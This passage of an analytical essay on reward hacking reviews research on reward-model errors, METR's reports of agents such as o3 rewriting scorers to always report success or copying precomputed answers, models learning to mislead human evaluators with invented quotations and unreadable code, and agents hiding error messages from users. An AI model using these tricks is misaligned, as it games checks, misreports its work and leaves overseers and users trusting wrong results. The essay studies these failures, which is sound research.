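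If the rater wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the best output is the only one above average, and training moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save any amount of training time if the best output starts out rare enough. The proof assumes that learning about one output teaches the model nothing about another. If the mediocre and best outputs share features, the model might not get stuck on the mediocre one even with correct ratings.

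They then tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to follow two instructions in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When it already followed both about equally often, either reward tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only the half-point reward worked.

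A second set of experiments trained four language models against 13 reward models, with another reward model standing in for true value. The usual test of a reward model is how often it ranks the better answer first. A version that doesn't penalise mistakes below the model's average rating usually predicted the results of training better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to improbable answers didn't consistently improve the predictions. The theory therefore leaves most of what makes a reward model good to train on unexplained.

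The neutrality argument concerns outputs that raters overrate, so it matters that the helpful errors are cases of underrating. By the same rule, though, overrating the best output would also speed up training. An error can accompany a gain in value if it favours something good that the base model rarely does.

### Whether training resembles selection

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models optimisation as selection, meaning keeping highly rated outputs. It notes that training also has inductive biases (tendencies to learn some solutions rather than others), too many to list. It still says that anyone who wants an AI to write safety plans should have light-tailed rating errors, a reason to expect training to differ importantly from selection, or a reason to expect dependence between error and value to help. A commenter objected that this treats selection as the default, although training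 and selection generally differ.

One of the post's authors replied that the biases exist, but that developers would have to engineer them to favour value over error, because training responds only to the sum of the two. He also said that in experiments by Gao and colleagues, overoptimisation set in at the same relative rate under reinforcement learning as under selection. He took this as a reason to assume that training does about as well as selection until someone shows otherwise.

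He is right that a bias need not favour value, but the bias in the example with the mediocre output favours whatever is already common, whether valuable or erroneous. Keeping only outputs rated above 0.8 returns the best output at once, however rare it is, whereas gradient training from the same base model can spend a very long time on the mediocre one. If a worthless trick with a rating of 1 replaced the best output, training would be just as slow to find it. Selection is therefore the better model of how an optimiser finds the rarest errors. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured can't settle this, because two methods could lose the same amount of value through different errors.

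Another commenter pointed out that people may judge research partly by its origin, which an AI can't change. If human authorship adds 2 points to a paper's rating, an AI's paper has to make up those 2 points some other way to get the same rating. The AI's highly rated papers will therefore differ from those of the past, and the old relationship between rating and quality may not hold for them. They might be better or more persuasive. Optimisation can still be modelled as selection, but only as selection from the papers the AI could write, not from those people have already written.

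### Whether extreme scores would give a trick away

Kwa and colleagues' theorem about KL penalties describes a model that behaves normally almost all the time but very rarely produces an output with an enormous rating. In an early version, they claimed that nobody watching the outputs could tell such a model from the base model. A reader objected that training has to sample those outputs for the model to learn them, and that ratings high enough to change the model would stand out. In the example where one answer per 100,000 has an error above a million, a run of a million answers would include about ten of them, and sorting the log by rating would put them at the top.

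The author called the criticism fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult". He still worried that future kinds of training might find such outputs without ever sampling them openly, or might be too opaque for people to inspect. The reader had allowed for one such case, in which a model works out how the reward is computed and produces the extreme output on its first try.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, has used outliers in this way. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a search for cheating by AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by writing and running code. Staff first checked unusually high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and found cheating. They then read every run on the same tasks and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores.

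Looking for unusually high scores was useless on HCAST, a set mostly scored as pass or fail, because a successful trick gets the same 1 as an honest solution. There METR used a second model to read the transcripts. Together the two methods found five cases in a set of older runs. High scores revealed three of them, and the second model found four. Outliers are therefore useful for finding the error in the theorem, which needs an enormous rating, but not very useful for finding the errors that a capped score allows.

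### How often agents cheat

METR found that OpenAI's model o3 used tricks such as taking an answer that the scoring program had already computed and changing the scorer so that it always reported success. These fit the 2023 description of a trick that puts a huge number in the rating box. METR did not reward the model for its scores, and thinks the model learned the behaviour in earlier training.

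o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST and roughly 30% of its runs on RE-Bench. On one task it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the difference may arise because RE-Bench lets the model see the whole scoring function, which makes the function easier to bypass and may also give the model the idea. But the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different software.

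Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. The model still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as scientific research with real consequences. More recent models vary widely. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. One of the test's developers said that simply telling a model to do its own work can sometimes be effective.

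Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports another comparison, by the security company Gray Swan. Over 25 scenarios, rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5's rate there was 4.1%, so the figures depend on the test as well as the model. Still, differences this large suggest that training hard for scores doesn't by itself determine which tricks a model will use.

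A low rate is ambiguous, however, because if developers lower the rating whenever a monitor catches a trick, the tricks that still raise the rating are the ones the monitor misses. METR therefore prefers repairing the scoring function, which removes the trick's advantage without rewarding concealment. How obvious a trick is can also affect whether it leaves true value unchanged. The tricks METR saw in 2025 mostly produced programs that failed in obvious ways, so nobody was likely to rely on them. A subtler trick with the same score could do more damage, because someone might use the result.

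### What a trick replaces

This kind of cheating is as specialised as the neutrality argument requires, since changing a scorer is unrelated to writing a good program. But the agent submits only one result per task, so a trick replaces an honest attempt. If an honest attempt would have succeeded 40% of the time and success is worth 10 points, using the trick loses 4 points on average. The loss is almost zero when the agent had almost no chance of succeeding honestly.

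METR's measurements of time horizons show how hard it is to know what was replaced. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. The model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

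| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the tricks as successes takes the score at face value, like a rating U. Counting them as failures is closer to the true value V of what the model submitted, since a stolen answer isn't a solution. But it may understate what the model could have done, because it might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. From other test scores and the general trend, METR judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

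*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extends METR's earlier tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks take people far longer and some need human judgement. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. On this task, the models neither produced useful designs nor persuaded the raters that they had.

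A trick that leaves true value unchanged can also become harmful as models improve. When a weak agent cheats on a task it couldn't have solved, the value is zero either way. But if a stronger agent uses the same trick to get the same score on a task it could have solved, the value of the real solution is lost.

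## What learned reward models over-reward

Most of the errors that training exploits in a reward model are more ordinary than an agent cheating by rewriting its own scoring program. If the reward model gives higher scores to longer or more confident answers, the model being trained learns to write them. Such an error is neutral if the answers' true value stays the same as training makes them longer or more confident.

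### The rise and fall of the gold score

Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model to train a summariser in 2020, and others soon did the same for question answering and general assistance. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people had often seen such optimisation go too far but hadn't measured the effect carefully, because measuring it takes a great many human judgements.

They avoided this cost by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They used its scores to choose the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. Next they optimised a language model for a smaller model's score and scored its answers with the gold model. The smaller model's score is the rating U here and the gold score is the true value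 V, so the error X is known for every answer.

As optimisation pressure grew, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·log d)

A score of 0 is the base model's average. The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β the later loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to 0 at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and it would take about 200 billion samples per prompt to return to 0.

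Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for reward models of every size, but β shrank steadily as the models got larger. So a larger reward model mainly delayed and reduced the later loss. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

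The size of the language model made much less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between rating and gold score was nearly the same. Two sizes are limited evidence, but they suggest that the errors come from the reward model and that a more capable language model doesn't automatically exploit them faster.

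### Why the fall suggests that error depends on value

If error and value are independent and normally distributed, the average rating and the average value both rise linearly with d. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation was 1 for value and 2 for error, reinforcement learning gives an average rating of 3.16d and an average value of 0.63d. Because the rise is linear, β in the fitted curves would be zero, and average value would never fall as d increases.

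Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimised answers move away from the ones the reward model was trained on. In other experiments, they had seen models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

Kwa and colleagues reached a similar view because the light tails they found in open reward models couldn't explain the fall if error was independent of value. They suggest that a model optimised for high error may activate features in the reward model that are bad by the true standard, but they don't identify any such features.

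They also allow that heavy-tailed error might be the cause, either in OpenAI's reward models alone or in the open ones too. If such error were independent of value, the gold score would fall no further than the base model's level. The fitted formulas have no such floor, and Gao and colleagues note that their β term implies an unlimited loss in the limit. Gold scores measured well below the base model's level would show that the error depends on value, but extrapolating the formulas can't show this, especially for best-of-n, where reaching such scores may require an absurd number of samples.

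Another weakness of the gold score as evidence about value is that it is itself a model's rating. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not transfer to real settings, for instance because reward models' scores are substantially correlated with one another. If the gold model gives padded answers two points too many and the smaller model learns to do the same, those points count as true value in the experiment, and the results don't show the harm from padding. The gold model could also underrate strange answers that people would find acceptable. To find out whether particular errors are neutral, researchers need to know which features the reward model overrates and judge the value of those features by some other means.

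### Triple spaces and invented quotations

Wang and colleagues (2026) audited Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, for such features. They rewrote answers to add an attribute without changing their length, then compared the change in the reward model's score with the verdict of a leading language model acting as judge. Of 17 candidate attributes, 10 raised the score but lowered the judge's assessment of the answer, according to the summary in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026).

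One of the ten was putting three spaces between words. This is close to a neutral error, since it makes a text uglier without changing its claims. It also fits the specialisation premise, because there is no reason for odd spacing to affect quality much.

Two others were a made-up quotation attributed to a named official and invented supporting details. A real quotation makes an answer more useful, and a reward model that can't check sources may give a fake one the same credit. Because the fake looks like evidence, it raises the rating and also lowers the answer's value by leading the reader to believe something false. A large effect on both error and value is therefore what one would expect from fabricated evidence, and needn't be the coincidence assumed in the premise.

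The audit doesn't show how common each type is. Its 17 attributes were suspected faults, so 10 out of 17 isn't the share of all errors that are harmful. The judge was itself a language model. Wang and colleagues also caution that a trained model may never learn to exploit a fault in its reward model.

### Apologies

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model learned to exploit this by apologising repeatedly, and the training run collapsed. The paper illustrates the case without giving numbers, so it shows that this can happen but not how often or how quickly.

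A single apology adds one sentence for the reader, but an answer made up mostly of apologies leaves little room for anything else. The harm came from repetition, as it did with the goblins in OpenAI's models.

The same paper gives some evidence that exploiting a reward model produces an unfamiliar kind of answer. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers hand-picked eight answers that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. They then compared the language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. The average similarity was 0.75 among normal answers, 0.67 among exploiting ones and 0.45 between the two groups, where 1 means identical. Some separation was bound to appear because people had picked the exploiting answers for looking different, but the result still supports the worry that the base model's average is the wrong guide to the value of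 heavily optimised answers.

### Length

Length is the best-known feature that reward models overrate, and its effect on value is mixed. Huang and colleagues trained two models with RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and again with their own addition, R2M, which keeps updating part of the reward model during training. They report answer lengths before and after training, along with raw and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers against those of a reference system.

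| Model | Training | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 2,218 | 15.8% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | RLOO | 3,174 | 26.0% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | RLOO with R2M | 2,911 | 31.2% | 24.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | None | 1,899 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B | RLOO | 2,186 | 30.2% | 28.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | RLOO with R2M | 2,011 | 38.2% | 34.5% |

Ordinary training made the Qwen model's answers 43% longer and raised its raw win rate by 10.2 points. The adjusted win rate rose by 6.4 points, so more than half of the apparent improvement remained after the adjustment. Even if the reward model overrated length, training also improved the answers, at least according to the judge's ratings.

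However, some of the extra length was probably unnecessary, because with R2M both models wrote shorter answers than after ordinary training and won more often. The Qwen model's results on a second test, MT-Bench, are less encouraging, since it scored 6.4 both before and after ordinary training.

Length can have such different effects because an extra paragraph may contain an explanation, a warning that the answer is uncertain, or padding. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it tells you nothing more about true value once you know the prompt and the answer's other features. They note that length often doesn't meet this definition, because it partly reflects things that matter.

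According to the 2023 argument, the largest errors should come from properties specialised for winning approval. But a reward model often learns to reward a feature like length because it correlated with quality in the training data, which is nearly the opposite of specialisation.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

When a reward model overrates length, developers can subtract a penalty for it. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this penalty may shift optimisation pressure onto other features that the reward model overrates, which they call reward bias substitution. This can happen because such features are correlated with one another and partly informative about quality. If overrating length were a separate, neutral error, the penalty would shorten answers without changing their value.

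To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a base model's answers vary in quality, length and confidence, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. True value is quality alone, but the reward model adds up all three, so its error is length plus confidence. Longer answers tend to be better (a correlation of 0.3), and confident answers tend to be worse (−0.3). Longer answers also tend to be less confident (−0.5) because they contain more qualifications.

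Reinforcement learning with τ = 1 moves the average of each feature by the sum of its covariances with everything that the reward model rewards. For quality, that is 1 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1. Removing the reward for length removes the 0.3 that length contributed:

| Average after training | Original reward | Reward for length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.2 | 0.7 |

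The correction shortens answers, but confidence rises sharply and quality falls by 0.3. Confidence rises even though its own reward hasn't changed, because the reward for length had been keeping it low.

Before the correction, the error as a whole was independent of quality. The reward model over-rewarded length, which went with higher quality, and confidence, which went with lower quality, and the two effects cancelled exactly. Training therefore reached the same quality as it would have by optimising for quality directly. The correction removed only the part of the error that helped, which was the extra reward for length.

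Whether the correction helps depends on the base model. Suppose longer answers tend to be worse in a different base model, with a correlation of −0.3, and everything else is the same. The same correction then raises quality from 0.4 to 0.7. Confidence still rises from 0.2 to 0.7, so the gain in quality makes it easy to miss that confidence has replaced length.

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by their effect on true value and on the other spurious features:

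| True value | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against the Skywork reward model that Wang and colleagues had audited. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran the training four times at each setting. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions and open-ended trivia questions, and asked them to state the probability that each trivia answer was right.

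| Measure | Base model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Training without a length penalty made answers slightly longer but barely changed accuracy or confidence, so any reward-model error it exploited was neutral on these measures. The larger penalty shortened answers as intended, but trivia accuracy dropped by 15 points while the model became slightly more confident. Its confidence also became less reliable at predicting which answers were right.

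The researchers interpret this as the pressure moving from length to confidence. Other work has found that reward models give higher scores to answers that state confidence and lower scores to correct answers that hedge, and a length penalty discourages hedging. But the four-point rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, and confidence alone doesn't explain why the model got more answers wrong. The researchers did not check whether the reward model gave the trained model's answers higher scores for confidence, and they did not measure refusals. With four runs, the 95% interval for trivia accuracy under the larger penalty is also wide, at 29% to 52%. The experiment is good evidence that penalising length lowered accuracy in this setting, but weaker evidence of how it did so.

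According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) saw something similar with a different reward model. They trained three language models with the same form of length penalty, which Singhal and colleagues had introduced, but the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training. Length could no longer be the cause, and the remaining fault was that the models refused too many requests out of caution. Miao and colleagues showed this through examples and did not measure whether refusals were rarer without the penalty.

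A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 14,375 answers by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt, apparently because telling people they are right takes fewer words than explaining why they are wrong. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on how readily the model gave up its answers when a user objected. A correlation between two features therefore makes it possible for training to substitute one for the other, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

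### Why a test on fixed answers can miss the problem

Researchers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, for example by confirming that the corrected score no longer correlates with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can reliably tell a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if it uses the true value of every answer in the set. Their proof constructs four base models for which every such test gives identical results, although the same correction succeeds in one and fails in another. In the invented example, too, the outcome changed because of how features occurred together in the base model's own answers.

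They also re-examined two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-n. One correction, post-hoc reward calibration, fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools answers to different prompts, but best-of-n only chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models gave higher scores to shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias. The length-adjusted win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

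The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes the direction in a reward model's internal representation that distinguishes long answers from short ones. It reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models and improved results for four of them. Correcting biases one at a time therefore risks substitution, but some corrections do better than others.

Tests on fixed answers still have some predictive value. In an experiment cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. To confirm that a particular correction works, though, researchers have to optimise against the reward model before and after the change, then compare both true value and the features that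 might have replaced the corrected one. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported all of this.

The same paper proposes subtracting different fractions of the reward for a feature, training at each fraction, and plotting the true value, which could show directly whether the feature is neutral. If a partial correction raises true value but the full one lowers it, the full correction overshoots. If every fraction lowers true value, the reward for that feature was carrying information about quality. A feature unrelated to quality and to everything else that is rewarded would give a flat line, at least in a simple model like the one above.

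### What this does to the idea of separate errors

The 2023 argument assumes that each property of an output independently affects the rating and value. That may be true of three spaces between words, but it isn't true of length and confidence, because changing one tends to change the other, along with the hedges and explanations that make an answer longer. Their effect on value therefore depends on the base model, how far training pushes the feature, and what else the reward model rewards.

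The total error can therefore be unrelated to value when its harmful and helpful parts cancel, but a correction can upset that balance. Repeated correction may not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons in k rounds would raise the final gold score by β·d·log k, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that one round of correction can move a bias somewhere else, and the next round starts from there.

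The evidence on individual features is uneven, and a language model supplied the judgement of value in most cases:

| Feature | Effect on rating | Effect on value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the smaller reward models overrated | Kept rising | Gold score rose, then fell | Gao and colleagues |
| Length | Presumably up, since training lengthened answers | Came with better answers, though shorter ones did better still under R2M | Huang and colleagues |
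| Three spaces between words | Up | Slightly worse to read, with the content unchanged | Wang and colleagues |
| Invented quotations and details | Up | Down, because they mislead the reader | Wang and colleagues |
| Apologies | Up | Training collapsed in one case, with no figures | Huang and colleagues |
| Stated confidence under a length penalty | Probably up, but not measured | Trivia accuracy fell from 56% to 41% | Lamparth and colleagues |

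## What human raters over-reward

People can catch many of a reward model's mistakes by reading the output. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised their summariser too hard, it wrote summaries with tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp", and people didn't prefer them. Errors that people share with the reward model are harder to find, because developers use people's judgement to check it. Those errors make up the other part of X, which is people's rating minus V.

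### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose rater i gives an output the rating

U_i = V + b + e_i,

where b is a mistake that every rater makes about this output, and e_i is that rater's own slip, which averages zero. If the slips have a standard deviation of 3 and b is 2, a single rating says little about b. Averaging 100 raters reduces the typical slip to 0.3, but the average is still 2 points too high. Agreement between raters doesn't reveal b either, since people who make the same mistake agree with each other.

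Neural networks do something like this averaging when they learn from many labels. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is at least slightly more common than any wrong one. The random labels are spread over ten digits, so the right digit gets about three labels and each wrong digit about two. This might suggest that mistakes in human ratings would make an AI system only slightly worse.

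But that result concerns random labels. If most people read a seven with a crossbar as a one, the most common label is wrong, and more data makes the network more confident in it. Yudkowsky claims that raters make regular, predictable errors of this kind. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes him as saying that the best explanation of people's ratings also predicts their errors. A reward model that fits its data well therefore learns the errors too.

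One participant in that dialogue thinks "bias" is too mild a word for ratings that can be far off, because it suggests they are roughly right everywhere. In one of the participant's everyday examples, queues at a theme park might take up 95% of the day but only 30% of what a visitor remembers. If visitors rate the park afterwards, the owners have little reason to shorten the queues, and asking more visitors won't help.

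A rater's momentary slip is independent of the output's value, so selecting for it wastes effort but does no harm. Best-of-n can select for slips if each answer gets only one rating, but a model can't learn to cause a slip that no feature of its output predicts. It can learn the systematic part of the error, b, and a feature that produces b may well affect value too.

### Approval and correctness

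To find out how such errors affect value, researchers need tasks with known answers and raters who don't know the answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used two such tasks and about 150 hours of human evaluation.

In the reading task (QuALITY), a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task (APPS), the model wrote a Python program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. They could run the program on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

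The researchers trained two versions of the reading model with PPO. One used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The other used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a reward when a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, higher than the 0.49 between those verdicts and true correctness.

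| Setting | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. (The last column covers only questions the model got wrong before and after training.) The evaluators hadn't become lazier. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

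If V is correctness, this result fits the neutrality argument, which predicts a higher rating and the same value. It looks less neutral if V includes what happens when someone relies on the output. Suppose 65% of the programs are wrong both before and after training. At the approval rates in the table, the share of all programs that are wrong and approved rises from about 19% to 31%. A wrong program wastes some time if the user rejects it, but may end up in use if the user accepts it.

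Some of the features that won approval can also be merits. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing statistics and quotations, but its arguments also stopped switching from one answer to the other, and that consistency is a virtue when the answer is right. The trained model's wrong programs were less likely to contain the obvious bugs that evaluators looked for first, which is a small improvement, but they were also harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests. A measure of correctness treats the two programs as equal because both are incorrect.

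Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, this training rewarded the right choice but not the explanation, so evaluators often said they were unsure. Ratings and correctness can therefore each improve without the other.

### Whether the answers could have improved

A later reanalysis casts doubt on the reading results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could score how good an argument sounded but could not check it against the text. In the reanalysis, the trained models picked the same letter, always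 A or always B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but they used a newer language model that reasoned before answering and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. It stayed close to chance when they kept the newer model but again cut its passages short and withheld them from the reward model, so most of the gain depended on the full passage. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retest the version with the task-specific reward.

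The flat correctness on the reading task therefore doesn't show whether the persuasive features were harmless or would have damaged a good answer. The original model was right about 52% of the time on two-option questions, where guessing gets 50%, so training could hardly lower that figure. It could also hardly raise it without the passage, which left persuasion as the only way to gain rating. Once an honest way to raise the rating was available, rating and accuracy rose together.

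The original authors defend their design in a reply printed with the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real people have no time to check long documents. Both points have some merit. A commenter objected that the paper had presented its setup as standard practice, and that others had cited it as a natural example.

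The programming result holds up better against criticism. The study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but even the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The original model solved about 35% of the problems, so correctness could have risen or fallen, but it hardly changed. This is the study's best evidence for neutral error, although it comes from ten evaluators and the rise in their error rate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). It also covers only the narrow mistake of trusting a program that passes a few easy tests.

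### Confidence

Raters use confidence as a shortcut when checking the facts would take too long. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several language models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and hid this instruction from the raters. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another rated overall quality, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers themselves checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error.

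The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the authors found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68.

A model that stops hedging also makes more claims, some of which will be false, so its added confidence is not a neutral error in the way a change of tone alone would be. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of tone from the effect of content, because the instruction changed both. The correlation of 0.68 doesn't show that raters were wrong to like assertive answers, since good answers may sound more assured. The authors knew what they were testing, so their own marks are also only an estimate of the truth.

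Complex language also correlated with higher quality ratings (0.53), but the more complex answers had fewer factual errors by the authors' count. Raters who give extra credit for long words may therefore be making a mistake that tends to favour more accurate answers.

Overall impressions also influence judgements of particular faults. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer deserves a low mark for relevance, but it's no more likely than others to contradict itself or get facts wrong. The crowdworkers marked it down for those faults as well. An error like this makes bad answers look even worse, so the error rises with value. It exaggerates differences in quality without reversing them, so an optimiser that exploits it still moves in the right direction.

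Factual accuracy had much less weight in overall ratings than refusing to answer. If two answers differ a little in accuracy and a lot in willingness to answer, raters tend to prefer the more willing one. Hosking and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that training strengthens this sort of preference. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models, which had no such training. But the models also differed in other ways.

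### Work that the rater can't see

Even a careful rater can make errors, because people who rate an AI agent often see only part of what it did, such as a log or a final message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who forms a belief about the hidden part and gives the rating that would be right on average if that belief were correct.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can run a command that hides error messages. Suppose, using invented values, that the installation works half the time and that a working installation is worth 10. A failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −8 because the user finds out later. A user who sees nothing in the log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, which would be worth 0. The user therefore rates a hidden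 failure at −0.8.

| Behaviour | Average true value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hide errors | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. If the user thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 62.5%, showing errors would get the higher rating. Hiding the error message is harmful here because the user needed it. Hiding a pointless warning would also raise the rating, but it might leave value unchanged or even improve it.

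Lang and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing the behaviour with the highest average rating to the behaviour with the highest true value. If neither is best by both standards, the top-rated behaviour has a higher rating but a lower value than the other, so its average error (rating minus value) must be greater. Average error equals average overrating minus average underrating. The top-rated behaviour must therefore have more overrating, which they call deceptive inflation, or less underrating, which they call overjustification, or both.

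Overjustification is the less familiar of the two. Their example is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to explain last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it, so they never discuss what to do next. The adviser no longer underrates the student and may now judge the work perfectly, but the meeting was less useful. Value can therefore fall without anyone overrating anything, because showing that work is good takes up time.

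The theorem doesn't settle whether exploited rating errors leave true value unchanged. It compares the top-rated behaviour with the best possible behaviour, which is better by definition, not with the base model. An assistant that hides errors could still be better than one that can't install anything. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who behaves exactly as modelled, and the experiments use simulated raters.

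### Feedback from users

Developers can also train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on the users' reactions over several rounds.

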